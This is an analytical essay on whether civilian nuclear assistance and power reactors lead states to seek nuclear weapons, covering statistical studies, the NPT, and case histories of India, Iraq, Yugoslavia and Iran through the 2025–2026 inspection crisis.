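In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow studied help from the IAEA rather than from individual governments. Using records of the agency's technical cooperation, they found that states receiving help with the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to pursue weapons. This finding is no reason to suspect the agency's work with hospitals and farms. It also doesn't settle whether the help or the interest in weapons came first. Member states propose the projects they want, and a government with military plans has more reason to ask for fuel-cycle work than for help with crop breeding.

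### Countries with power reactors

Miller asked whether nuclear energy programmes lead to weapons. He counted a country as having a programme if it was operating or building a reactor to produce electricity. He left out research reactors, which many countries have without ever generating nuclear power. He thought testing the effect of nuclear know-how in general would be nearly circular, because building a bomb requires some.

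On his list, 28 countries had a nuclear energy programme at some point up to 2009 and never pursued weapons. That count overstates the evidence a little, because seven of the 28 inherited their reactors at independence and four never finished building theirs. Of the 17 that built and ran their own, several, including Finland, Japan and Sweden, faced serious threats nearby.

Of the 17 countries that pursued weapons, only five had an energy programme beforehand: Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan. Some of these cases are doubtful. Iran had suspended work on its Bushehr reactor when it began its weapons programme during its war with Iraq. Only Argentina had an operating power reactor, and scholars disagree about whether it ever meant to build a bomb. Five other countries, including France and South Korea, started building power reactors only after they had begun pursuing weapons.

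Miller then compared how likely countries with and without nuclear energy were to start a weapons programme in a given year between 1954 and 2000.

| | Country-years | Chance of starting a weapons programme, per year |
|---|---|---|
| No power reactor operating | 5,606 | 0.25% |
| Power reactor operating | 592 | 0.17% |
| No power reactor operating or being built | 5,418 | 0.20% |
| Power reactor operating or being built | 780 | 0.51% |

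In data covering the same countries and weapons programmes, nuclear energy appears to slightly reduce the risk of a weapons programme when only finished reactors are counted. If reactors under construction are also counted, the yearly risk appears about two and a half times as high in countries with nuclear energy as in those without.

### What a higher risk amounts to

The last two rows amount to a 150 per cent increase in risk, but the absolute increase is about 0.3 percentage points a year, or three extra weapons programmes for every thousand country-years. A supplier deciding whether to sell one reactor could reasonably regard that as small.

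The risk adds up over time, though. Over twenty years, a country at the lower risk has about a 4 per cent chance of starting a weapons programme, compared with about 10 per cent for a country at the higher risk. Among thirty such countries, one would expect roughly one programme at the lower rate and three at the higher. Two additional programmes would be a serious matter for a regime meant to prevent them, even though most of the thirty countries would never have tried.

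The percentages in the table correspond to only 15 new weapons programmes, four of which began in countries that were operating or building power reactors. If nuclear energy made no difference, four or more of the 15 would fall in that group by chance about 11 per cent of the time. This figure is sensitive to how researchers classify one or two countries. Counting five programmes in the group instead of four would lower it to about 3 per cent, which researchers would usually call statistically significant, while counting three would raise it to 29 per cent.

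The same shortage of cases affects every study of why states seek nuclear weapons. Researchers have reported more than thirty significant predictors of proliferation, but there have been so few weapons programmes that several of these could easily be coincidences. New datasets can't increase the number of countries that have tried to build weapons.

### Allowing for other differences

Countries with nuclear energy tend to be richer and more industrial than others, and could build a bomb more easily even without power reactors. Some also have nuclear-armed allies and less need of a bomb. Miller used logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of an event while holding the others constant. He tried three measures of nuclear energy, each with three sets of controls:

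- only the passage of time;
- time, industrial capacity and income per person;
- political factors as well, including rivalry, recent military disputes, form of government, openness to trade and alliances with nuclear powers.

Nuclear energy was associated with lower odds of pursuing weapons in seven of the nine models, but none of the nine estimates was statistically significant. The estimate closest to significance came from the simplest model that included reactors under construction, and it shrank once the model adjusted for wealth and industry. After that adjustment, countries with energy programmes had 40 per cent higher odds of starting a weapons programme in a given year. Countries with a large industrial base had about seven times the odds of those without.

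Miller deliberately left out some factors that might seem obvious, such as NPT membership and the number of nuclear specialists a country had, because an energy programme might lead to weapons through them. If it does so by training nuclear engineers, for example, comparing countries with equal numbers of engineers will hide the effect. He added several such factors in later checks and tried other lists of weapons programmes, with similar results.

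The analysis makes a large effect less likely but does not rule one out. In the simplest model, the estimate and its p-value imply that the true odds could plausibly be anywhere from slightly lower to more than eight times higher. If the model with economic controls is about as uncertain, its 40 per cent increase is compatible with odds less than half as high or more than four times as high. Miller acknowledges that he has few cases, but replies that most of the estimates are small and negative, whereas the usual view predicts a strong positive effect. This is a good argument against the claim that reactors commonly cause weapons programmes, but it is weak evidence on whether they somewhat increase a small risk.

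There is even less evidence on which countries succeed in getting weapons. Four of the nine countries that sought weapons while they had an energy programme obtained them (France, India, Pakistan and South Africa), compared with three of the eight that had none (China, Israel and North Korea). With 17 cases and seven successes, the difference would reach the usual threshold of significance only if at least six of the successes were among the nine countries with energy programmes. A test this small would almost certainly miss a moderate advantage from nuclear energy.

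Reclassifying North Korea alone would change the success rates. Miller counts it as having no nuclear energy programme, but an international consortium began building it a power reactor in 2002 and stopped the following year, three years before its first nuclear test. If North Korea is counted as having a programme, the success rates become five in ten with nuclear energy and two in seven without, a difference that could still easily be due to chance. On some other lists, countries without energy programmes succeeded more often.

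Neither outcome includes countries that stop just short of a weapon. According to data that Miller cites, 21 countries have built enrichment or reprocessing facilities without acquiring nuclear weapons, and 15 of these had energy programmes. Such a country could build a bomb fairly quickly, and may gain some bargaining power from that. Miller thinks this is much less dangerous than an arsenal, which is surely right, but a bargain that leaves many countries in this position depends heavily on their continuing to decide against building a bomb.

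### Scrutiny and dependence

If reactors make a bomb technically easier to build, energy programmes can have no overall effect on the spread of weapons only if something else holds countries back. Miller proposes that foreign governments watch countries with energy programmes more closely, and that those countries have more to lose if suppliers cut them off.

As evidence of closer scrutiny, he used sixty declassified American intelligence assessments of fifteen countries that were pursuing weapons. Analysts underestimated the weapons programme in 15 per cent of assessments of countries with nuclear energy and 52 per cent of assessments of countries without it. They overestimated it in 48 per cent of assessments with nuclear energy and 15 per cent without, which leaves 37 per cent and 33 per cent correct. Analysts were therefore barely more accurate about countries with nuclear energy, and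 mainly just more suspicious of them.

Suspicion may still restrain a government, because it can bring pressure before the government is close to having a weapon. But the sample is weak evidence for this, because officials chose which assessments to release, and the sixty judgements cover only fifteen countries, so they are far from independent.

The evidence on sanctions is consistent with this. When countries with nuclear energy programmes were pursuing nuclear weapons, the United States imposed sanctions over the weapons effort in 29 per cent of years, compared with 9 per cent for countries without energy programmes. The difference remained after Miller controlled for relations with Washington and for the stricter American laws in force after 1976. One reason may be that Washington has more to withhold from a country with an energy programme, such as fuel deliveries.

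Few countries can run power reactors by themselves. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had operating nuclear energy programmes, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, and 11 of them belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. A buyer could try to enrich its own uranium, but this would draw the suspicion it wanted to avoid.

Sweden's case shows how dependence can build up. Its planners started an energy programme in the late 1940s partly to prepare for a weapon, with plutonium as a by-product of electricity. By the early 1960s the plan was in trouble, because the power reactors used American heavy water and using them for military purposes would have gone against the spirit of Sweden's agreement with Washington. A reprocessing plant also would not pay for itself in civilian use until 1975. Officials in the energy programme concluded that reactors using enriched uranium and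 ordinary water made more financial sense, but these needed American fuel, which came with inspections. The United States kept that fuel cheap to encourage the choice. Choosing the cheaper way to generate electricity made it harder for Sweden to build a bomb, though this was not its only reason for giving up the weapon.

In 1977, Taiwanese officials met to discuss American pressure over their nuclear programme. Most said Taiwan had to accept Washington's terms, because nuclear plants would soon provide half its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. The United States also threatened reactor supply as part of its pressure on South Korea, and Canada threatened to stop a reactor sale unless Seoul gave up a planned reprocessing plant. Washington could also threaten to withdraw military protection from both countries, so it is uncertain how much influence nuclear supply had on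 its own.

These cases also complicate Fuhrmann's argument about bureaucracies. Nuclear officials in Japan had a strong interest in keeping the programme peaceful, because a weapon would put uranium imports at risk. After North Korea's test in 2006, people in the industry opposed even discussing a Japanese bomb. An energy establishment may push for weapons if it can supply itself but oppose them if it depends on foreign trade.

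A country's dependence on foreign nuclear suppliers does little to prevent it from building a bomb if the suppliers are unwilling to use that dependence as leverage. France developed its bomb before the United States had a firm policy against proliferation, and used the same reactors to produce electricity and plutonium. South Africa's leaders believed that sanctions would continue because of apartheid even if they gave up the bomb. The United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan in the late 1970s, but later waived them for other foreign-policy reasons.

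American influence over nuclear supply has also declined. In 2017 American companies had export contracts for only four of the roughly 60 reactors under construction worldwide, and Russia was the dominant supplier. Miller suggests that the United States could instead apply pressure by restricting access to banks and trade, as it did with Iran before the 2015 nuclear agreement, though he doesn't think success is guaranteed.

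Governments that want a bomb can also learn from this and avoid power reactors. North Korea built its plutonium reactor secretly, and American intelligence first noticed it in 1982, two years after construction began. In 1983 the CIA reported that it could identify no weapons programme in Iraq, and judged that Iraq's chances of having a weapon in the 1990s depended on buying a large reactor abroad. Iraq turned to secret enrichment instead. If determined governments choose secret programmes, countries with energy programmes will look restrained partly because the most dangerous countries are not among them. Power reactors would then be less alarming, but this pattern would not show that they restrain anyone from seeking weapons.

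### Why the kind of help matters

The studies conflict less once it is clear how different their subjects are.

| Study | What counts as help | Outcome | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuhrmann | Civilian cooperation agreements | Starting a programme; acquiring a weapon | More likely, especially under threat |
| Kroenig | Enrichment or reprocessing technology, bomb designs | Acquiring a weapon | More likely |
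| Brown and Kaplow | IAEA help with the fuel cycle | Pursuing a weapon | More likely |
| Miller | Power reactors, operating or being built | Starting a programme; acquiring a weapon once started | No clear difference |

Miller suggests that the restraints he describes work mainly on energy programmes, in which case all the findings could be true. Losing an IAEA project or tearing up a cooperation agreement does a government little harm, while losing fuel for its power stations may do it a great deal. Outsiders also watch a large plant more closely than they watch a few scientists training abroad.

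If so, the results are a problem for a bargain based on knowledge. A buyer depends on its supplier for fuel, as Italy and Japan did in 1975, but not for what it has already learned. In Stafford and Trager's model, the bargain holds because the laggard can still race. In the nuclear record, a recipient's continuing ability to build weapons seems more like the source of the danger, and its dependence on supplies seems to restrain it. The comparison is rough, since a reactor sale includes a good deal of training and none of the studies measures knowledge directly.

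Fuhrmann's findings on nuclear power fit this reading poorly. He found that supplying power reactors also raised the likelihood of weapons, and that agreements related to nuclear energy, analyzed separately, were associated with more pursuit of weapons. This may be because a government can sign several agreements and train its specialists without ever building the plant that would make it dependent. Or the countries that signed many agreements may have differed from the start in ways that neither researcher accounted for.

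### Who receives help in the first place

Researchers cannot assign reactors to countries at random and then compare which ones build nuclear weapons. Security concerns strongly influence what help governments request and which governments suppliers choose to help. Statisticians call the resulting distortion a selection effect.

In his own dissertation, Fuhrmann found that states already pursuing nuclear weapons were more likely to receive civilian technology, while states that had legally committed not to acquire weapons were less likely to receive it. Some of the association between civilian help and weapons may therefore reflect reverse causation, with the wish for a weapon leading to the help.

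The finding also counts against the idea that suppliers were honouring a bargain, since they would then have given priority to countries that renounced weapons. In the treaty's early years, reactors and fuel went to countries outside it, which is consistent with the dissertation. Gibbons's evidence that suppliers demanded more after 1974 does not necessarily contradict this, because an average over half a century can hide a change in policy.

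In a separate analysis of the same agreements, Fuhrmann found that suppliers helped their allies and the enemies of their enemies, and that democracies also helped other democracies. These choices distort the comparison in different directions. An enemy's enemy faces a threat and has more reason than most to want a bomb, so help to such countries will appear to cause weapons programmes even if it has no effect. An ally under a nuclear guarantee has less reason to want one, so help to allies will look safer than it is. Nobody can tell from the agreements alone which distortion is larger.

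Controlling for alliances, rivalries and past disputes deals with some of this, as does checking whether help came before the weapons programme. Miller compares a country's reactors in one year with its decisions in the next, but a one-year gap is too short to account for a government that plans a decade ahead. Sweden began preparing for plutonium from its power reactors long before it had any. If it had gone on to build a bomb, a dataset would have shown nuclear energy first and weapons second, and researchers might have concluded that the reactors led to a decision that was in fact made at the start.

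The opposite error is also possible, because suppliers may refuse to build reactors for countries they distrust, which would make energy programmes look safer than they are. Miller finds attempts to deny reactors to Libya and Iran, both of which had already started weapons programmes. Only the attempt against Libya succeeded, and he sees little sign that refusals were common. He also considers whether countries with nuclear energy were simply easier to pressure. They were less open to trade and less likely to receive American aid than other countries, which suggests they were not. But they were more likely to have a nuclear-armed ally, which suggests that some of them were easier to pressure.

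Some critics deny that civilian nuclear assistance makes a bomb any easier to build. Jacques Hymans, for instance, argues that foreign assistance can damage a weapons programme if the recipient state manages its scientists badly. This is hard to test by counting agreements, because the count doesn't show what a country's laboratories did with the assistance.

### Whether the treaty restrains its members

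Selection is an even greater problem for studies of the NPT, because a government that has never wanted a bomb gives up nothing by joining. Suppose there are 100 states, of which 90 have no interest in nuclear weapons and all join. The other ten want a weapon, but four of them join anyway, perhaps for cover. If the treaty changes nobody's behaviour, all ten start weapons programmes. That is about 4 per cent of members and all of the non-members, so a simple comparison would wrongly credit the treaty with cutting the risk by 96 per cent.

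Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016), in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, tried to account for this by estimating how inclined states were to commit to treaties and adjusting for it when comparing members with non-members. They still found that states that had ratified the NPT were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. In the book *Signing Away the Bomb* (2022), Kaplow also judges the non-proliferation regime a surprising success.

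This is better evidence than the raw difference between members and non-members, but a country that is generally willing to sign treaties may still want a bomb. India joined the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons but refused to join the NPT. A measure based on its other commitments would make it look like a fairly willing treaty partner, even though it strongly objected to the NPT and had specific reasons for wanting a weapon. If many governments are like India, some of the treaty's estimated effect is still due to the motives that led them to join or stay out.

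Membership also did not stop Iraq, Libya and North Korea from running weapons programmes. A treaty can lower the average risk among its members and still do little about the few most likely to cheat.

Even a sound estimate of the treaty's overall effect wouldn't show how much of the restraint came from the civilian help. Suppose that membership halves a state's risk of starting a weapons programme, and that the help it receives doubles that risk. The state's risk would be unchanged, and the treaty would have done better without the offer of technology, unless that offer persuaded the state to join. To separate these effects, researchers would need to compare states with similar motives that joined with and without significant help. Too few states came close to a bomb for this comparison to mean much.

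## Country histories: India, Iraq, Yugoslavia and Iran

Country histories can often establish whether the plutonium in a country's bomb came from a reactor it had received. A dataset can record that the country received the reactor and later tested a bomb, but it can't establish the source of the plutonium. The histories also let readers ask separately whether outside help advanced a weapons effort, whether inspectors noticed, and whether anyone enforced the rules.

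India, Iraq, Yugoslavia and Iran each had a weapons effort at some time, so their histories can't show how often civilian help leads to one. A single case can show that a particular route to a weapon exists and how it worked, but not what the government would have done without the help.

### India and the donated reactor

In 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, largely as development aid. The United States sold India about 19 tonnes of heavy water for it, and the reactor became known as CIRUS, for "Canada-India Reactor, US". Heavy water slows neutrons while absorbing very few of them, which lets a reactor run on natural uranium. India could therefore make the fuel itself without depending on anyone's enrichment plant.

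CIRUS started up in 1960 with a thermal power of 40 megawatts. A reactor of this type makes roughly a gram of plutonium per megawatt-day. If CIRUS ran for 70 per cent of the year, it would make about 10 kg, a little over one significant quantity.

India opened a reprocessing plant at Trombay, near Bombay, in the mid-1960s to extract the plutonium from the spent fuel. An American company helped design the plant, which used a chemical process that the US government had declassified. American institutions also trained more than 1,100 Indian scientists and engineers between 1955 and 1974.

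Canada's agreement limited the reactor and its products to peaceful purposes, and the American heavy-water contract contained a similar promise, but neither provided for international inspection. In 1970 the United States told India that it would regard a nuclear explosion as a breach of the heavy-water contract, and in 1971 the Canadian prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, sent Indira Gandhi a similar warning about the reactor.

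India exploded a device made with CIRUS plutonium on 18 May 1974. It called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion and said it had kept its promises. This claim was more plausible then than it sounds now, because the United States had its own programme to use nuclear explosions for excavation, and the NPT provides for members to share in the benefits of peaceful explosions. But a nuclear device powerful enough to dig a harbour could also be used to destroy a city. Raja Ramanna, a leader of the Indian project, said in 1997 that the device had been a bomb.

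Civilian help contributed more directly to a weapon in India than in the other three countries, though Indian scientists designed the device and ran the reprocessing plant. The arms-control analyst Joseph Cirincione, quoted in *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (Hymans 2011), therefore overstates the role of foreign help when he says of the Indian bomb, "We basically gave it to them." India also built a larger plutonium-producing reactor of its own in the 1980s, so it could probably have built a bomb without the CIRUS reactor, perhaps a decade later.

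Canada required inspections of the power reactors it sold India from 1963, and the United States required them for the reactors it sold. India took the plutonium for its test from CIRUS, the reactor that nobody inspected. This is some evidence that inspections deter diversion, but CIRUS was also the easiest source because it had been running for over a decade before the first Canadian power reactor started up.

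The penalties for India's 1974 test were uneven. Canada suspended nuclear cooperation within days and ended it in 1976. The United States kept supplying fuel for the Tarapur power station for several years, and France took over when American law blocked further deliveries. The suppliers' new export rules mostly affected other buyers. In 2008, after 34 years of supply restrictions, India regained access to the market and kept its weapons. At American urging, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted it from the requirement to place all its nuclear facilities under safeguards, although India had tested more weapons in 1998 and was still outside the NPT. India shut down CIRUS in 2010 as part of its arrangement with Washington.

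### Iraq's two programmes

Unlike India, Iraq belonged to the NPT and accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material. The Soviet Union supplied Iraq with a research reactor, which began operating in 1967 at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. In the 1970s France agreed to sell Iraq a larger one, Osirak, with weapon-grade uranium as fuel, and Italy sold Iraq laboratories for handling radioactive material. Israel destroyed Osirak in June 1981, before it started up.

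Historians disagree about what the raid on Osirak achieved. Some argue that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium, especially with French technicians on site, and that the attack turned a loosely organised interest in weapons into a large secret programme. After 1981, Iraq put most of its effort into enriching uranium where inspectors would not look.

Iraq's main method of enriching uranium was electromagnetic separation, which uses large magnets to sort uranium atoms by weight. The United States had used it for the Hiroshima bomb, then abandoned it as inefficient and declassified much of the technology. In the late 1980s Iraq added centrifuges, using drawings and advice bought from German engineers. The designs came from Urenco, the British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium for civilian power stations.

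Most of the equipment for the secret programme therefore came from outside the declared civilian trade. The reactors and laboratories provided trained staff and a plausible reason to buy things abroad, and they nearly provided the bomb material too. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash project to extract the highly enriched uranium from its French and Soviet reactor fuel and make one weapon within months. IAEA inspectors checked this fuel about every six months. The agency estimates that fresh fuel of that kind can be turned into bomb parts in one to three weeks, so Iraq could have made the parts between visits. Bombing in January 1991 stopped the project, and the IAEA learned of the project only in 1995, after a senior official defected.

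Inspectors had correctly verified what Iraq declared. They visited the declared buildings at Tuwaitha while Iraqi scientists worked on enrichment in other buildings on the same site. The safeguards agreement allowed the agency to request special inspections of undeclared locations, but the agency had never requested one and had little intelligence to justify doing so.

The Security Council changed this in April 1991 by making access part of the terms that ended the war. That June, inspectors followed a convoy of trucks and photographed magnet parts on them while Iraqi guards fired into the air. Iraq admitted the enrichment programme in July. The inspectors then destroyed or dismantled its facilities, and by early 1994 the agency had removed the last of the reactor fuel from the country. For states that had not recently been defeated in a war, the broader remedy was the Additional Protocol.

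Iraq's safeguards obligations have been enforced more thoroughly than any other state's, but this happened because Iraq had invaded Kuwait. Later events showed that accurate inspections restrain other governments only if those governments accept the findings. In March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded anyway, and American investigators later confirmed that the programme had ended in 1991.

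### Yugoslavia and the scientists who could leave

India and Iraq suggest that trained people are dangerous because their training stays with them. Hymans argues that reliance on people's skills can also make technology hard to transfer, and he disputes the common assumption that a recipient gets whatever a supplier gives. Research on technology transfer in other fields has found that blueprints and equipment are of limited use without tacit knowledge, the skill that comes only from hands-on experience. Suppliers often can't or won't pass this on.

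Hymans adds a political obstacle. A bomb takes years of committed work from a country's best scientists, on a secret project that many foreign colleagues disapprove of. The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished three ways people respond to an organisation they are unhappy with: loyalty, voice (arguing for change) and exit. Hymans reasons that foreign training and contacts make scientists more likely to choose voice or exit, because a scientist with a reputation abroad is harder to order about and can find a job elsewhere.

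He chose Yugoslavia as a hard test of this idea. Josip Broz Tito's government founded a nuclear institute at Vinča, near Belgrade, in 1948, and became interested in a weapon at about the same time. During the 1950s and 1960s, when suppliers imposed few controls, the country received generous help from the United States, the Soviet Union and European states. The Soviet Union provided a reactor that started up at Vinča in 1959, and Norway helped with reprocessing. If civilian assistance reliably builds the capacity to make weapons, Yugoslavia should have made good progress toward one.

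Yugoslavia's nuclear weapons programme faded during the 1960s. Hymans attributes this partly to its scientists' foreign ties, which made them more inclined to argue with the regime or leave, and so hastened the programme's collapse. Inspections and penalties cannot explain this first failure, because there was little of either at the time. Tito's government took up the idea again after India's nuclear test, and its successors dropped it in the 1980s without having come close to a bomb.

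A count of agreements does not include visiting scientists who never go home. Hymans also notes that some of the political scientist Philipp Bleek's statistical models linked civil assistance to fewer weapons. Bleek suspected that a missing variable had produced the result, but scientists' choices would be another possible explanation.

Yugoslavia was also fairly poor, and its leaders' interest in the bomb came and went, so it is hard to tell how much the scientists' independence mattered. A harsher government can stop scientists from either objecting or leaving. Around 1980, Saddam Hussein's government imprisoned two leading nuclear scientists who had studied in Britain. Hussain al-Shahristani refused to work on a weapon and remained a prisoner until he escaped in 1991. Jafar Dhia Jafar went back to work after his release and led the enrichment programme. Hymans accepts that civil cooperation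 helped some states towards a weapon while it held others back.

The help also left 48 kg of highly enriched uranium at Vinča, enough for about two bombs. An American and Russian operation removed it in 2002, decades after the first weapons effort had lapsed.

### Iran's suppliers, open and secret

The United States began nuclear cooperation with Iran in 1957 and supplied a research reactor in Tehran that started up in 1967. Iran ratified the NPT in 1970, and its safeguards agreement took effect in 1974. The Shah then planned more than twenty power reactors, and a West German company began building two at Bushehr, on the Gulf coast. Iran also bought a stake in a French enrichment plant, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) set up a course for Iranian nuclear engineers.

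Most of this stopped with the 1979 revolution. The United States cut off fuel for the Tehran reactor, the German company left Bushehr unfinished, and Iran never received enriched uranium from the French plant. Iranian officials have often given this history as their reason for wanting to make their own fuel. The grievance is real, but it doesn't explain why they kept the work secret. Iran bought its first centrifuge designs in 1987, during its war with Iraq, when it also had reasons to want a bomb.

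The American contribution to Iran's later weapons capability was modest but lasting. Iranian scientists irradiated uranium in the Tehran reactor and separated a small amount of plutonium from it without telling the IAEA. In 2010 Iran justified enriching uranium to almost 20 per cent by saying the same reactor needed the fuel. Training had mixed effects. Ali Akbar Salehi, who earned his doctorate at MIT in 1977, later ran Iran's atomic energy organisation while it expanded enrichment, then negotiated the technical limits on enrichment in 2015.

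Iran got its centrifuge technology from a network led by Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco. Khan took centrifuge designs and lists of suppliers home to Pakistan, where he ran the plant that enriched uranium for the country's nuclear weapons. He and his associates then sold the technology abroad through companies and middlemen in several countries. Iran bought drawings and parts in 1987 and more in the 1990s. North Korea also obtained centrifuge technology, and Libya bought centrifuges and a weapon design.

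No government had shared this technology with Iran as part of the nuclear bargain. Khan had stolen it from a civilian industry that had good commercial reasons to develop it, and suppliers' later refusal to export enrichment plants could not undo the theft. His career also complicates any simple version of Hymans's argument, since his years in Europe gave him both the chance to stay and the knowledge that made him valuable in Pakistan. The network began to collapse in late 2003, after the United States and its partners intercepted a shipment to Libya, and Libya gave up its programme. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004. Pakistan's president pardoned him the next day, and he never stood trial for the sales.

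### Disclosure in 2002 and the deal of 2015

In August 2002 an exiled Iranian opposition group revealed an enrichment plant under construction at Natanz and a heavy-water plant near Arak. The inspectors had not known about Natanz, partly because the rules at the time required Iran to submit the design of a new facility only 180 days before nuclear material was due to arrive. Iran could therefore build a plant for years without reporting it.

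But Iran had broken other rules. It had imported uranium from China in 1991 without declaring it and had used some of it to test centrifuges. In 2003, inspectors took environmental samples and found traces of highly enriched uranium, which contradicted Iran's initial story that it had developed its centrifuges without foreign help. Later analysis largely supported Iran's explanation that the traces had arrived on second-hand parts from Pakistan. The IAEA concluded in 2015 that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to a bomb until the end of 2003, and said the agency had found no credible indications of such work after 2009. Inspectors were slow to detect the programme but reconstructed much of it once they knew where to look.

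Enforcement was even slower. The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, more than three years after the disclosure. The Council told Iran to stop enriching uranium, then imposed several rounds of sanctions when it did not. Meanwhile, Iran went from a few test centrifuges to about 19,000 installed ones.

The 2015 agreement between Iran and six powers was closer to an exchange. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, keep a stockpile of at most 300 kg, run only about 5,000 of its oldest centrifuges and apply the Additional Protocol. In return it got sanctions relief and some help with civilian projects, including a redesign of its heavy-water reactor. American officials estimated that the limits lengthened the time Iran would need to produce enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year.

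Inspectors repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the main limits. But President Donald Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, arguing among other things that the limits were temporary and that the deal left out Iran's missiles. Iran stayed within the limits for about another year before it began to exceed them. The stronger party left while the weaker one was complying, and the agreement gave Iran no way to make the United States return.

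By 2021 Iran was enriching uranium to 60 per cent. In February of that year it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and ended inspectors' access to the workshops that made its centrifuges. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the agency has since been unable to establish how many centrifuges Iran has. Even before the bombing, therefore, the agency was monitoring Iran's uranium much better than its centrifuges.

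### The attacks and the missing uranium

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement because Iran had failed since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several undeclared places. The same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning. The United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety.

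The agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent when the attacks began, and inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of it. At 60 per cent, it would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The standard formula for enrichment work implies that going from 60 to 90 per cent takes only about 1 per cent of the work needed to make weapon-grade uranium from natural uranium, so a small plant could do it.

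The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be working. The state of the stockpile is less clear. According to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, the agency believes more than 200 kg of it is still at one site. In February 2026 the agency saw regular vehicle traffic in satellite images of the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. It asked to inspect the tunnels, but Iran refused.

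Diplomats have said they believe the new enrichment plant is in the Isfahan tunnels, but the agency told its members in November 2026 that it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Outsiders also have no count of the centrifuges, so they cannot rule out a small hidden plant supplied from the old stockpile. This does not show that Iran has built one, and Iran denies wanting a bomb.

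### Inspectors' access since 2003

Access has depended heavily on what Iran was getting or hoping to get at the time.

| Period | What inspectors could see |
|---|---|
| December 2003 to February 2006 | Declared sites, plus wider access under the Additional Protocol, which Iran applied provisionally |
| February 2006 to January 2016 | Declared nuclear material and facilities, with some extra monitoring from late 2013 |
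| January 2016 to February 2021 | Declared sites, the Additional Protocol again, and centrifuge workshops |
| February 2021 to June 2025 | Declared nuclear material and facilities, but not the workshops |
| June 2025 to February 2026 | No bombed sites; nearly every undamaged facility at least once |
| March to November 2026 | The Bushehr power station only |

Inspectors returned to Iran in late 2025 after months of bargaining. Iran had passed a law in July suspending cooperation with the IAEA. In September its foreign minister and the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections would resume. Iran cancelled it on 20 November, the day the agency's board passed a resolution demanding information about the uranium. Even so, PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* reports that by February 2026 inspectors had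 visited every undamaged facility except a power plant still under construction.

Grossi attended indirect talks between the United States and Iran in Geneva on 17 and 26 February. Two days after the second meeting, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and inspections stopped. They resumed at Bushehr on 1 June. Between the new attacks and its June report, the IAEA could check only three of Iran's 22 declared nuclear facilities, the units at Bushehr, one of which is operating. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports the same pattern for the quarter before the November board meeting.

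Bushehr is also the part of the programme that depends most on a foreign supplier. Russia finished the reactor that the German company had abandoned, supplies its fuel and has agreed to take back the spent fuel. This fits the argument, based on the statistical evidence, that dependence on supplies restrains a recipient better than training does. But Iran may let inspectors in simply because Bushehr has no enrichment plant to hide and escaped serious damage.

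### Who is to blame for the lost access

Iran and the Western powers disagree about why the agency lost track of the uranium. The United States, Britain, France and Germany told the board in November that no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from returning, and accused Iran of stonewalling. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that the loss "has a cause", which he said was the attacks on facilities under safeguards, according to Mehr News' *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats*. He pointed out that the agency's governing bodies had condemned Israel's raid on Osirak in 1981 but not the much larger attacks on Iran.

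Both accounts are partly right. The attacks interrupted inspections that had been tracking Iran's declared uranium, and fear of another attack gives Iran a reason not to reveal where the uranium is. But Iran has let inspectors into other sites when it chose to, and the safeguards agreement gives it no right to suspend inspections. The IAEA's board also found Iran non-compliant before the bombing. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) dates that finding to June 2026 and attributes it to the refusal of access, but the IAEA's chronology dates it to June 2025 and ties it to the older investigation.

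After making that finding, the board took nearly fifteen months to report Iran to the Security Council. ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) counts three postponements. The board voted to report Iran on 9 September 2026, by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions. Russia and China voted against, and few observers expect the Council to act because either country can veto action. Earlier United Nations sanctions had already returned in 2025, after talks on reviving the 2015 deal failed.

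Military attacks stopped enrichment at Iran's known plants, at least for a time, which sanctions had not done. But they could not erase what Iranian engineers had learned, and they caused inspectors to lose track of the most dangerous uranium. While that uranium is missing, no one can judge whether the attacks did more to delay a bomb or to encourage one.

Diplomacy has not yet restored inspectors' access. The United States and Iran reached a ceasefire in April 2026 and an interim memorandum in June. Grossi signalled that inspectors would visit the enrichment sites as part of the memorandum, but Tehran insisted that visits would come only after a final agreement, according to AP's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026). The memorandum soon collapsed over shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran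 talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026).

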